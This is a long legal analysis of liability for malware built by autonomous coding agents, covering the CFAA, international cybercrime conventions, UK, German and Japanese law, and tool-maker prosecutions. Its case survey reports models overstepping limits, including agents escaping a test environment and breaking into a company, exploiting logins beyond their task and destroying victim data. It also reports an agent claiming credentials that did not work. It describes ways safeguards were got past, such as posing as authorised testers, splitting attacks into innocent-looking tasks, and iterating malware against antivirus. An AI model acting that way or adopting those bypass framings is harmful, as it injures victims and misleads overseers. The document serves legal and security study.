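# Who bears liability when an autonomous coding agent produces working malware

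## Coding agents, malware and the parties who could be liable

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and revises code over many steps toward a goal, with little human direction. Programmers use coding agents to fix bugs, build websites and move data between systems. Criminals and intelligence services also use them to make malware, which is software that damages computers, takes them over or extracts data from them without permission. When malware harms someone, the person who asked for it is the obvious one to punish and sue. But that person usually used a product that one company sells and a model that another company trained, often running on servers that a third rents out.

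Lawyers and legislators disagree about which of these parties should be liable for the harm, and courts have had few chances to decide. The main US federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a July advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, reports no case on criminal liability under the CFAA for autonomous hacking by an AI agent.

### How a request becomes working malware

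A language model on its own returns text. Someone who asks it for a program gets a draft, and a long draft rarely works the first time. For example, a component may be missing, or two parts may expect data in different forms. The person then needs the skill to find the fault. A coding agent also does the debugging. It plans, writes code, runs it, reads the error message or test result, then changes the code and runs it again until the program passes. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) calls language models "copilots" and agents "autopilots", because an agent takes actions on the user's behalf as well as producing content.

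The test at the end of the loop can be anything a computer can check, including whether antivirus software raises an alarm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report from the developer of the Claude models, describes a Russian espionage group whose agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware. After each detection, the agents modified and rebuilt the program until no product flagged it. In May 2026, the security company Sophos found similar activity inside a customer's network. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes about a dozen agents writing malware and testing it against three vendors' protective software, each agent on its own virtual machine. They produced nearly 80 modules. The operator later used the results to steal data and deploy ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

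A coding agent supplies tested, working malware, whereas the reader of a hacking manual or forum post has to build it from instructions. The agent can then use the malware too, since the same loop that debugs a program can also run commands on somebody else's network. When the model is a hosted service, every one of these steps passes through the AI company's computers.

### The chain of parties

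The developer is the company that trains the model and supplies it, either as a hosted service or as downloadable weights. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so the developer loses control of it on release. A deployer is any organisation that puts an agent to work or builds a product on it. It may be a product company that builds a coding tool on the model by adding the loop, the access to files and the interface, or a bank that uses an agent to maintain its own software. The user gives the agent its task. Intermediaries are hosts, internet providers and tool sellers whose products or services others use to cause harm. A host, for example, rents out the servers that store the malware or launch the attack. The last party is the victim, which often has people depending on it, such as patients or customers.

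Real attacks rarely fit these roles so neatly. In *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*, Markovic (2026) reports Sophos's finding that the group behind the Aur0ra ransomware gave stolen logins to agents running in the coding assistant Cursor. Some of the work ran on Cursor's own model, Composer, and some on models from Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot. The company behind Cursor was therefore both developer and product company for some steps of an intrusion, and only product company for others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports that the group targeted ten victims between April 8 and May 26, 2026, while OODA Loop notes that Reuters counted at least seven confirmed breaches. Each of those victims would have to work out which company's model did which part of the damage before deciding whom to sue.

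An attack may also lack one of the parties in the chain. The criminal in IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that anyone can download, so he could use a model without going through a product company. A victim can also be mistaken for the user. Criminals steal API keys, the credentials with which a customer's software calls a hosted model, and use them to run attacks, so the activity appears under the name of the key's owner. Anthropic found that one politically motivated hacker kept up a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

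### Three situations

Liability depends largely on what the user asked for. The clearest case is deliberate misuse, where the user asks for malware or an attack. The agent is then an instrument, and Alston & Bird doubt that a court would treat an intrusion differently because an agent carried it out rather than ordinary software.

Liability is harder to assign when the user gives a vague or lawful task and the agent attacks something to complete it. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to collect competitors' prices, and the agent reaches a page that requires a login and exploits a flaw to get past it, which the owner never asked it to do. Alston & Bird expect the argument to depend on foreseeability, meaning whether someone who gave that task to an agent with known hacking abilities could have predicted unauthorised access, and whether going ahead amounts to knowingly taking part.

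In the remaining situation, the agent acts against its operator's instructions. For example, a security agent with permission to probe one network might enter another. OpenAI's models did something similar in July 2026, when they escaped an isolated test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The CFAA may well forbid this kind of access, but a prosecutor would struggle to find anyone who intended it.

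These can be hard to tell apart. An operator who had ignored an earlier incident or switched off safety controls would find it hard to argue that the next break-in was unforeseeable. Deliberate misuse seldom looks deliberate to the developer, because people who want malware usually say they want something else.

### Deliberate misuse on record

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a person in the United Kingdom who had used Claude to build ransomware and had been selling it on criminal forums since at least January. Kits cost between $400 and $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written or fixed the encryption, or the parts that evade detection, without the model. The seller advertised the kits as being for education and research, which presented them as dual-use software, meaning software that has lawful uses, such as security testing, as well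 as harmful ones. Because the kits were sold, the person who asked for the malware and the people who attack with it are strangers to each other. Anthropic banned the account and named no victim of the kits.

Another criminal in the same report used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 from each. The agent helped decide which data to take and how much to demand. Its standing instruction file described the work as authorised security testing.

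A case three months later involved far less human labour. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to target roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one sequence, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The operators posed as staff of legitimate security firms, and their framework split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent in isolation. Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work, so people had to check its results.

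The group behind the best-known AI-run attack of 2025 relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools and wrote little malware of its own. A liability rule that covered only AI-written malware would therefore not cover most of that attack.

VoidLink is nearly the opposite case, a large piece of malware with no attack. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) uses files that the developer left exposed on a server to reconstruct how the malware was made. The developer, probably one capable person, began in late November 2025 with a commercial coding product called TRAE. The developer first had the AI write a development plan, with a 20-week schedule for three teams that did not exist, and then had it carry out the plan in short stages. By December 4, about a week in, the program worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. The researchers then gave the recovered plans to the same product,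 which produced code that resembled the original, stage by stage. This is good evidence that the agent could have written most of the code, though the workflow still left testing and integration to the human.

The opening instructions told the model not to write code or give technical details of attacks. Check Point suspects this was a way around the model's safeguards, but cannot rule out that the developer simply wanted a plan first. Researchers caught VoidLink early, and according to Security Boulevard's *VoidLink Represents the Future of AI-Developed Malware* (2026), nobody had used it in an active attack. Without an attack, a civil case would have no plaintiff, though a prosecutor might still find an offence.

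The cases of 2026 are larger and cheaper. In *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, Sela (2026) traced a campaign that ran three open-source agent systems against hundreds of retailers with almost no human supervision. In six days in September, it launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies. The stolen data included at least 600,000 payment card records. At one victim, the agent's cleanup routine destroyed the company's data, causing much more damage than card theft requires.

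It is less clear how far these attacks run without people. *JADEPUFFER* (Paganini, 2026) reports the security company Sysdig's assessment that an AI agent carried out a ransomware attack from start to finish with no human at the keyboard. By contrast, *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu) found a mixture of human typing and agent activity in an attack on European schools. The newest case, from late November, also points to human involvement. The Rhysida affiliate wrote notes in Russian so that each new agent session could pick up where the last had stopped, and the notes included a rule against trying stolen credentials without his approval. Most of what he tried failed, and IntelFusions reports that his successes came from leaked passwords and one unpatched flaw.

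These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can do all the typing while a person decides whom to attack. Anthropic reviewed operations from December 2025 to August 2026 and found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned them into money. Those human decisions are what matter legally, since deliberate misuse nearly always involves a person who wanted the harm.

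Nobody knows how common this is. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 percent of them, or about 560, used AI for offensive tools such as malware. That figure covers only the accounts that one developer caught. The sources also have interests of their own, since Anthropic could be a defendant in a case about its own models and the security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe. Reports based on recovered files, such as Check Point's and Sela's, deserve more trust than estimates of how much of the work an AI did.

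### A hospital's claim, and the legal terms it needs

In a hypothetical case, a user with $100,000 in assets asks a hosted coding agent for ransomware and gets it. A small product company sells the agent, which runs on a large developer's model. The ransomware reaches a hospital chain, which loses $50 million.

The user has committed a crime and owes the hospital its losses. If a court takes everything the user owns, the hospital recovers 0.2 percent of its losses and is still short by $49.9 million. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, meaning too poor or too hard to reach to pay what a court awards. The hospital will therefore seek payment from the product company and above all from the developer, and it will need a legal reason why they should pay.

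Criminal liability is of little use to the victim. The state brings a criminal case, must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and seeks punishment, such as prison or a fine. In a civil case the victim sues, usually for money, and in the United States normally has to show only that its account is more likely true than not. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) allows both criminal prosecution and civil suits by victims with enough qualifying loss.

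Either way, the hospital or the prosecutor must prove the mental element of the crime or civil claim, which may be intent, knowledge or recklessness. Under the CFAA, the defendant must have acted knowingly, and for some offences intentionally. The user plainly did, but the two companies probably learned of the ransomware afterwards, if at all. Ignorance is not a complete defence, because a court can treat a defendant who deliberately avoided confirming the facts as having known them. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine, called wilful blindness, in *Global-Tech v. SEB* in 2011.

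Secondary liability is liability for helping or encouraging someone else to commit a wrong, or for profiting from it. The hospital would argue that the user committed the wrong and the companies helped. Much of the argument would again concern what the companies knew, because selling a general-purpose tool to a stranger who turns out to be a criminal does not ordinarily make the seller liable.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. It doesn't require anyone to have known about this user or this attack. The hospital would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, took less care than a careful developer would have, and thereby caused the loss. Each of these points can be disputed, starting with whether a developer owes any duty to a hospital it has never dealt with.

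Under strict liability, the hospital would not have to prove that the developer was careless. It would still have to prove that the model caused the kind of harm the rule covers, but a developer with excellent safeguards would be just as liable as a careless one. American courts have long applied strict liability to people who use explosives.

Vicarious liability is liability for the acts of someone working on one's behalf, so even a careful employer is liable when an employee drives carelessly on the job. Kolt quotes the standard American definition of agency from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*: one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and subject to their control, and the other consents. Software is not a person and cannot consent, so the doctrine applies to a coding agent only by analogy. Even if a court accepted the analogy, it would not help this hospital much, because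 the agent wrote the ransomware on behalf of the user, the defendant with $100,000. The doctrine would help a victim far more if a solvent company had given the agent lawful work and the agent had carried out the attack while doing it.

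## Holding the user liable under the law on hacking tools

On one view, only the user did anything wrong in the hospital's case. The user wanted ransomware, got it and sent it to a hospital, while the product company and the developer sold the same service to many people who wanted ordinary software. On this view, the state should prosecute the user, the hospital should sue the user, and nobody should pursue the companies unless they wanted the harm too.

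The moral argument for holding the user liable is that guilt depends on intent. The same encryption code can protect a laptop or lock a hospital's records, and the difference is whether the owner of the files agreed. The user knows this, so the rule is clear to the person who has to obey it, whereas a developer would have to predict what millions of strangers will do.

The view also leaves security researchers free to build tools. A tester hired by a bank to break into its network needs working attack software, often the same software that criminals use. A law against the tools themselves would affect testers first, because they work openly under their own names.

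Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues for broader user liability. He would hold users liable for their agents' crimes when they acted intentionally or recklessly, and strictly liable when the risk was commonly known. He would also make it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI's guardrails. However, he would hold developers liable too for harm to the public, so he only partly supports the view.

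Laws on hacking tools long predate coding agents, and most depend on intent. The laws differ on whether the police can act before the malware has harmed anyone.

### The Budapest and UN conventions

Article 6 of the 2001 Budapest Convention, reprinted in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), requires member states to criminalise dealing in hacking tools. The tool must be a device or program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access or damaging data. The person must intentionally and without right produce, sell, procure, import or distribute it, or otherwise make it available, and must intend someone to use it for one of those offences. Possession with the same intent also counts, though a state may require several items.

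Article 6 exempts tools that serve another purpose, such as the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. A tester who writes ransomware to check a client's backups, with the client's permission, commits no offence under the article.

The word "primarily" was a compromise. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters considered covering only tools that have no use except crime, but feared that prosecutors would rarely be able to prove this. They also rejected covering all tools and making liability depend on intent alone. According to the report, the compromise should usually exclude dual-use devices.

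Article 6 fits a user who has an agent write ransomware. The ransomware exists mainly for crime, and the user procured it even if a court decided that the agent, or nobody, had "produced" it. The agent itself does not fit the article's description of a hacking tool, because its main purpose is ordinary programming. A model that someone retrained to write malware and sold to criminals would be much more likely to qualify.

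The treaty's other provisions do little to extend liability to the developer. Article 11 covers aiding and abetting, but only by someone who intends the offence to happen. Article 12 covers companies whose leaders commit an offence for the company's benefit, or whose poor supervision lets a natural person under their authority do so. The hospital's attacker does not work under the developer's authority, and the agent is not a natural person, so the supervision rule applies to neither.

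The UN Convention against Cybercrime copies much of the Budapest Convention's rule on hacking tools. In the text the Council of the European Union published, Article 11 has the same "primarily" test, the same intent requirement and the same exception for authorised testing, and it adds "obtaining" to the list of acts. The rule on accomplices in Article 19 is looser, because it covers intentional participation "in any capacity" and leaves out the Budapest Convention's requirement that the helper intend the offence. A country could read this as covering a supplier that knowingly helps a criminal without caring whether the crime succeeds.

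The testing exception may protect testers less than it seems to. According to a critique in CyberScoop, the treaty's ban on hindering a computer system could cover red-teaming (simulated attacks that look for weaknesses). That ban is in a different article of the treaty from the exception, and a tester's only protection there is the phrase "without right".

The UN treaty does not yet bind any state. The UN General Assembly adopted it on December 24, 2024, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, and it takes effect only after 40 states have joined. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories and three ratifications on December 4, 2026. The United States had not signed. The Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*) lists the three states that ratified as Qatar,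 Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Azerbaijan has already narrowed how Article 11 applies to it, so most dealing in hacking tools is a crime there only if it causes serious harm.

### Whether the UK offence could reach a developer

The UK went further than the Budapest Convention required. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply an article intending it for use in a hacking offence. It is also a crime to obtain one in order to use it that way or supply it for such use. A user who orders ransomware from an agent for either purpose therefore commits an offence on receiving it, before any attack. The maximum sentence is two years.

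Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act also covers anyone who supplies an article "believing that it is likely to be used" in a hacking offence, even if the supplier does not want the offence to happen. The article does not have to be mainly for crime. The Budapest Convention, by contrast, covers only tools designed or adapted "primarily" for committing an offence, which excludes most dual-use tools.

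Every large developer knows that some users will misuse its agent. The official notes to the *Police and Justice Act 2006*, which added section 3A, deal with a similar case, in which a defendant has supplied a quantity of articles. The prosecution must prove its case about at least one particular article, and the defendant's belief that a certain proportion would go to criminals is not enough. If a developer has a million accounts and expects 100 of them to make malware, the chance of misuse for any one account is 1 in 10,000, which is too low to call likely.

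This reasoning suits software sold as separate copies. Whether it applies to a hosted model is less clear, because all million accounts share one model. A prosecutor could argue that the model is a single article, and that a developer who expects 100 criminals among its users believes this article is almost certain to help in an offence.

The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, undercuts this argument. Because the Act does not define "likely", the guidance lists five questions for prosecutors: whether the article was developed primarily, deliberately and solely to commit an offence; whether it is sold widely through legitimate channels; whether it is widely used for legitimate purposes; whether it has a substantial installed base; and how its use in the offence compared with its original purpose. For a mainstream coding agent, the answers to all five weigh against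 prosecution. The guidance does not bind courts, but prosecutors who follow it may decide not to bring a case.

A prosecutor would do better to treat the malware as the article. When a hosted agent delivers ransomware to a user, the company that runs the service has arguably supplied it. If the company's investigators read the conversation, conclude that the user is about to attack a hospital and leave the account open, the company could well be guilty, because they believed that a particular customer would misuse a particular program. Under the guidance, mere suspicion is not enough, so an automated warning that nobody read would hardly suffice.

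A developer that knows about a particular criminal is therefore at much greater risk under the offence than one that only knows the statistics. The developer of an open-weight model does not see how people use it after release, so it would rarely come to believe that a particular user is likely to commit a crime with it. But the guidance contrasts tools distributed to a vetted list of security professionals with tools posted openly, which does not help a company that lets anyone download its model.

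British security researchers have worried about section 3A from the start. In 2008, Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* reported that the government had issued guidelines after lobbying by an industry worried about its dual-use tools. Researchers still depend on prosecutors' discretion for much of their work. One told The Record about admitting to a senior police officer that their company had accessed a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told them not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. The government has since promised to reform the Act through a National Security Bill, and the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* calls for a clear statutory defence. A law based on intent protects researchers from prosecution only if they can show their intent early enough.

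### Germany's ruling on dual-use tools

Germany had the same dispute and settled most of it in court. Section 202c of its Criminal Code, in force since 2007, punishes anyone who prepares a data-theft offence by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit one. Other sections extend the rule to altering data and sabotaging computers. The head of a security company, an academic and a computer user complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the section made their ordinary tools illegal.

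In 2009 the court declined to take up the complaints because it found that the three complainants were not at risk under section 202c. The section covers a program only if someone developed or modified it for use in crime, and that intention must be outwardly apparent. A program that is merely suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, does not qualify. The court added that a tester who obtains real malware for authorised work lacks the intent to prepare an offence.

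On this reading, a general coding agent is clearly outside the section. The ransomware it writes is harder to classify, because the agent has no criminal purpose of its own. A court would probably look at the user's instructions, which show what the user wanted. These are often better evidence than police have about hand-written malware, although users in the recorded cases often told their agents that the work was authorised testing.

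### What the CFAA covers

The United States has no general federal offence of writing malware. The main provision on malicious code, section 1030(a)(5)(A) of title 18, applies to someone who knowingly transmits a program, code or command and by doing so intentionally causes unauthorised damage to a protected computer. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system, so locking a hospital's files qualifies. A protected computer is, in practice, almost any computer with an internet connection.

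Other parts of the CFAA cover people who break in intentionally and then cause damage recklessly, who take information without authorisation, or who threaten damage to extort money. The user's liability is harder to establish when nobody told the agent to attack.

Someone who writes ransomware and keeps it on a laptop has not transmitted it or damaged anything. To convict that person, a prosecutor has to rely on attempt, which requires a substantial step towards an attack, or on conspiracy, which requires an agreement with someone else. Tool makers with human partners and customers can be charged with conspiracy, but a lone user with a coding agent probably cannot, because software cannot be party to a criminal agreement. The developer of VoidLink, who apparently worked alone and whose malware nobody had used, would be hard to charge under the CFAA but much easier to charge under section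 3A.

Federal law partly fills the gap with a ban on making, selling or advertising devices that are primarily useful for secretly intercepting communications. In other cases, prosecutors can charge the maker with aiding and abetting a customer's hacking. When prosecutors charged a well-known researcher over banking malware in 2017, the legal scholar Orin Kerr explained that making or selling malware is not in itself a federal crime, so the government has to show that the seller meant to further the buyer's crime.

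This leaves American researchers fairly free to build tools, although they can still face legal trouble for using them. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp view on the DoJ's new guidance for prosecutors* points out that the guidance does not stop state prosecutions or civil suits by companies.

The CFAA lets a victim sue the violator if the loss is at least $5,000 in a year or the attack meets one of a few other conditions, such as impairing medical care. The same subsection rules out claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software. The hospital can therefore sue the user under the CFAA, but it would need another law to sue the developer for building the agent carelessly.

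### How prosecutors proved intent against tool makers

The easiest people to prosecute are those who both sell a tool and attack with it. The Crown Prosecution Service cites *R v Mudd*, in which a British teenager wrote a program that floods websites with traffic, used it himself and sold it to others. He and his buyers made 1.7 million attacks with it, and his own attacks left little doubt about what he thought the program was for. The Court of Appeal upheld his custodial sentence but cut it from two years to 21 months.

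The American cases are more useful because prosecutors did not need to show that several of the defendants had hacked anyone. Three of these defendants sold remote access tools, which let a person control a computer from somewhere else. IT departments use such tools every day to repair staff laptops.

Alex Yücel, a Swede, sold a remote-access tool called Blackshades for about $40. It could record keystrokes and turn on a webcam. It could also encrypt someone's files and display a ransom demand, which no IT department needs to do. Yücel ran the operation as a business, with a marketing director and customer-service staff. He pleaded guilty in New York to distributing malicious software, and in 2015 a judge sentenced him to 57 months in prison. By then, police in over a dozen countries had arrested more than 90 people, including buyers as well as sellers.

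The case against Taylor Huddleston of Arkansas was closer. He sold NanoCore for $25, and said after his arrest that he had built it as cheap remote-management software and had cut off customers who misused it. But he had advertised it on Hack Forums, where many of the buyers were hackers. In 2017 he pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions and admitted that he had intended criminal use. He was sentenced to 33 months in prison. His plea also covered Net Seal, a licensing system that another man had used to sell 3,000 people a program that records keystrokes. Licensing software is harmless in itself, so Huddleston's liability for Net Seal depended on his knowing what this customer was selling and helping him sell it.

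Colton Grubbs of Kentucky sold LuminosityLink for $39.99 to more than 6,000 customers. He too called it a tool for system administrators, but he advertised that buyers could install it without the victim noticing and that antivirus software would not remove it. He and his associates answered customers' questions about getting into computers without permission. When he learned that the FBI was about to search his flat, he hid a laptop in his roommate's car. He pleaded guilty and received a 30-month prison sentence in 2018.

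Marcus Hutchins, the researcher whose case Kerr discussed, became famous in May 2017 for stopping the WannaCry ransomware. The FBI arrested him in Las Vegas three months later. As a teenager he had written code for Kronos, malware that steals banking passwords, and a partner had sold it. Prosecutors had his chat messages and a recorded call from jail in which he discussed writing code that went into banking malware. He pleaded guilty to two of ten counts in 2019. The judge gave him no further prison time, partly because of his later work protecting people from malware.

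All four defendants pleaded guilty, so no appeal court ruled on how much evidence of intent is enough. Each case included evidence from outside the main function of the code: who the seller advertised to, what the advertisements promised, and what help the customers received. The person in Britain who sold Claude-built ransomware kits "for education and research" would face the same kind of evidence, having offered the kits on criminal forums.

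Roman Storm helped create Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency from many people so that outsiders cannot trace it. People use it both for ordinary financial privacy and to hide stolen money. At Storm's trial, prosecutors argued that he knew North Korean hackers were laundering money through the service and kept running and profiting from it. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions.

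Storm's case is the closest to that of a developer that knows about misuse and carries on. But the count on which the jury convicted him covers sending money that the defendant knows is linked to crime, so knowledge was enough under that statute. The CFAA has no equivalent provision for supplying software. Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said merely writing code without ill intent is not a crime.

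### People who used AI

The best-known conviction for making malware with AI comes from Japan, where writing malware is a crime in itself. The Penal Code forbids creating it, without good reason, for use on other people's computers, and the maximum penalty is three years in prison. A 25-year-old man from Kawasaki with no background in IT had pieced together ransomware in 2023 by questioning several free chatbots. According to the police, he said he wanted to make money and thought he could do anything if he asked AI. Nobody reported any damage. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court gave him a three-year sentence, suspended for four years.

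Japanese police have since arrested younger people. In February 2025 they announced the arrests of three boys aged 14 to 16, who allegedly used ChatGPT to improve a program that broke into Rakuten Mobile's systems and opened phone lines to resell. In December 2025 they arrested a 17-year-old over an attack on an internet café chain that exposed the data of about seven million customers. He too allegedly used ChatGPT. Prosecutors didn't need a theory about AI in any of these cases, because each involved a person who wanted the program and a law against making or using it.

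In December 2024, without waiting for a prosecutor, Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants in Virginia, partly under the CFAA. Members of the group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, allegedly collected API keys that customers had exposed online, used them to enter AI accounts, including accounts on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and resold the access with instructions for getting around the safeguards. The court let Microsoft seize a website, which hampered the group but did not send anyone to prison. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The buyers mostly made sexual images of celebrities and other abusive content, so this is not a malware case, but it shows that a company with access logs can identify people behind false names in several countries.

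US policy now also focuses on the user first. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Section 4 tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer" under the CFAA and the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud. It specifically mentions people who use AI agents to take data for criminal purposes.

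Section 4 of the order creates no new crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists Section 4 as an ongoing task with no due date, whereas most of the order's other tasks had deadlines of 30 or 60 days. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the order imposes no formal obligations on AI developers. The order also gives private parties no right to sue, so the most a hospital might gain from it is closer attention from prosecutors.

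### The hospital and the user nobody can reach

The user who attacked the hospital is plainly guilty under the CFAA, and the ransom demand adds a charge of extortion. In England, the user could face life imprisonment if the attack created a significant risk of serious damage to human welfare. If the police had found the ransomware before the attack, they could have charged the user under section 3A or the Japanese law, but an American prosecutor would first have needed evidence of an attempt.

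Suing the user achieves little more than convicting him does, because he is judgment-proof, meaning he can't pay the damages. If he handed over everything he owns and then paid $1,000 a month out of his wages, he would need more than 4,000 years to pay the rest.

Critics add that this user is unusually easy to prosecute. Many attackers live in countries that will not extradite them, and some work for those countries' governments. Others stay anonymous, and Krook treats anonymous users as a separate problem because nobody can establish what an unknown person intended.

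Defenders of the view can reply that punishment and compensation serve different purposes, and that prison can deter a person who has no money to lose. Attackers abroad can also be caught, because they travel and make mistakes. Moldova arrested Yücel and sent him to New York, and the FBI arrested Hutchins as he was leaving a security conference. A hosted agent makes investigation easier, since the company may hold the user's instructions, payment details and a record of every command. The hospital can insure itself against a cyberattack, as it does against arson, and the attacker's inability to pay does not make the company that supplied the agent guilty.

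Most of this holds for criminals who use a hosted service and live or travel within reach of the police. It fails for the Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, whose members have little reason to fear an American court. It is also weak for attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines, because no company keeps a log, and for those who use stolen API keys, because the activity is logged under the key's owner, who is also a victim.

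Those who point to insurance accept that the attacker will not pay, and they leave the cost with the hospital or with everyone who buys the same insurance. The comparison with matches is also imperfect, because the shop's involvement ends with the sale, while the company behind a hosted agent is still supplying the service as the agent writes and tests the ransomware. Defenders can answer that a company may supply the service without knowing what the customer is doing, and that their rule already covers a company that knows and wants to help.

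## Holding developers liable only if they meant or encouraged the misuse

On a middle view, a developer is liable for a user's malware if it intended or encouraged the misuse, but not if it merely knew that some users would make malware. American courts developed this rule in disputes over video recorders, file-sharing software, social media, guns and internet access. Courts still have to decide what counts as intent.

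The first argument for the rule is that people use the same product for a lot of lawful work. Security testers need its attack capabilities, and most users do no security work at all.

Knowing that some customers will commit crimes is also morally different from joining in. Every phone company knows that drug dealers use its network, but few people would call the company their accomplice. A developer similarly knows that some of its users will commit crimes, but not which ones. It has not chosen these users or done anything for them that it doesn't do for everyone.

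A developer can also obey this rule by controlling its own conduct, such as what it advertises and which customers it seeks. Without a requirement of intent, it is hard to see where liability would stop, because the company that rents out the servers and the bank that processes the user's subscription payments also know that some of their customers are criminals.

### Video recorders and file sharing

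In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because its owners were taping broadcasts. The Supreme Court found that most owners taped programmes to watch them later, which was lawful, and found no evidence that Sony had tried to profit from unlawful taping. Because the recorder was capable of commercially significant lawful uses, the Court refused to hold Sony liable merely for selling it, even though Sony knew that some buyers would infringe copyright. The Court took this reasoning from patent law, which lets a court presume that a seller wants buyers to infringe a patent if the part it sells is useful only in someone else's patented machine, but not if the part has many uses.

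A general coding agent passes this test easily. But the Supreme Court limited the protection in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a case against two companies, Grokster and StreamCast, that gave away software people used to swap music and films. According to the opinion, a statistician working for the copyright owners found that nearly 90 percent of the files available on one network were copyrighted. The lower courts had ruled for the companies, because the software had lawful uses and the companies could not see which files people copied.

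The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside. *Sony* stops a court from inferring bad intent from the product alone, but does not protect a company whose words and actions show that intent. StreamCast had advertised to users of Napster, a file-sharing service that copyright owners were suing, and an executive had written about capturing "the flood" of users if a court closed it. Both companies had helped customers who wrote in asking about playing copyrighted films. Neither had tried to filter infringing files, and both earned more advertising revenue as copying grew. The Court treated the missing filters and the revenue as supporting evidence, but wrote that the revenue alone would not have proved intent. It also wrote that ordinary technical support does not make a seller liable.

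Japan's Supreme Court decided a similar dispute in a criminal case. Isamu Kaneko, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, released the file-sharing program Winny in 2002. Police arrested him in 2004, and a Kyoto court fined him 1.5 million yen for helping two users infringe copyright. The Osaka High Court acquitted him in 2009 because he had not urged anyone to infringe.

The Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 2011 but found the High Court's test too narrow. Under its own test, someone who supplies dual-use software is an accomplice if they know and accept either that a specific offence is about to happen or that users who offend will probably be more than rare exceptions. About 40 percent of the files on Winny appeared to infringe copyright, so misuse was common enough to meet the second condition. But Kaneko had warned users against illegal copying, and four of the five judges were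 not convinced that he had recognised and accepted misuse on that scale.

For a mainstream coding agent, the American and Japanese tests give the same result. If 100 users in a million make malware, those users are plainly exceptional. The results could differ for an agent that has no safeguards and whose customers are mostly criminals. In Japan, its developer could be guilty even without advertising to criminals, if prosecutors proved that the developer knew who its customers were and accepted what they would do.

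### When help becomes participation

A malware victim would probably rely on the general law of aiding and abetting rather than on copyright cases. The leading modern decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). An ISIS gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, and one victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a statute that makes people who aid terrorist attacks pay damages. The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and did too little to remove the group.

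The Court required three elements: someone must have committed a wrong, the defendant must have been generally aware of its role in illegal activity, and it must have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. The family had adequately alleged the first two but not the third. The companies treated ISIS like their billion-plus other users, and their algorithms matched its videos with viewers as they did any other videos. Nothing connected the platforms to this particular attack. The family mainly complained that the companies had failed to act, but it could not identify a legal duty that required them to.

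However, the Court treated help and knowledge as a sliding scale. A court can more readily infer that the defendant meant to take part when the help is direct and extraordinary, while the plaintiff needs stronger evidence of intent when the help is remote. The Court left open whether a company could be liable for selling a terrorist group goods so dangerous that a later attack was foreseeable. Justice Jackson, who joined the opinion, added that different allegations and a fuller record might lead to a different result.

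A helper can be liable without knowing every detail of the crime. The Court discussed an earlier case in which an appeals court held Linda Hamilton liable for a killing her partner committed during a burglary. She was not there, but she turned the goods he stole into usable money. Her help was so regular that it supported all his burglaries, and violence was a foreseeable result of them. Someone who launders ransoms for a gang is in much the same position, but a developer that sells the gang an ordinary subscription is not.

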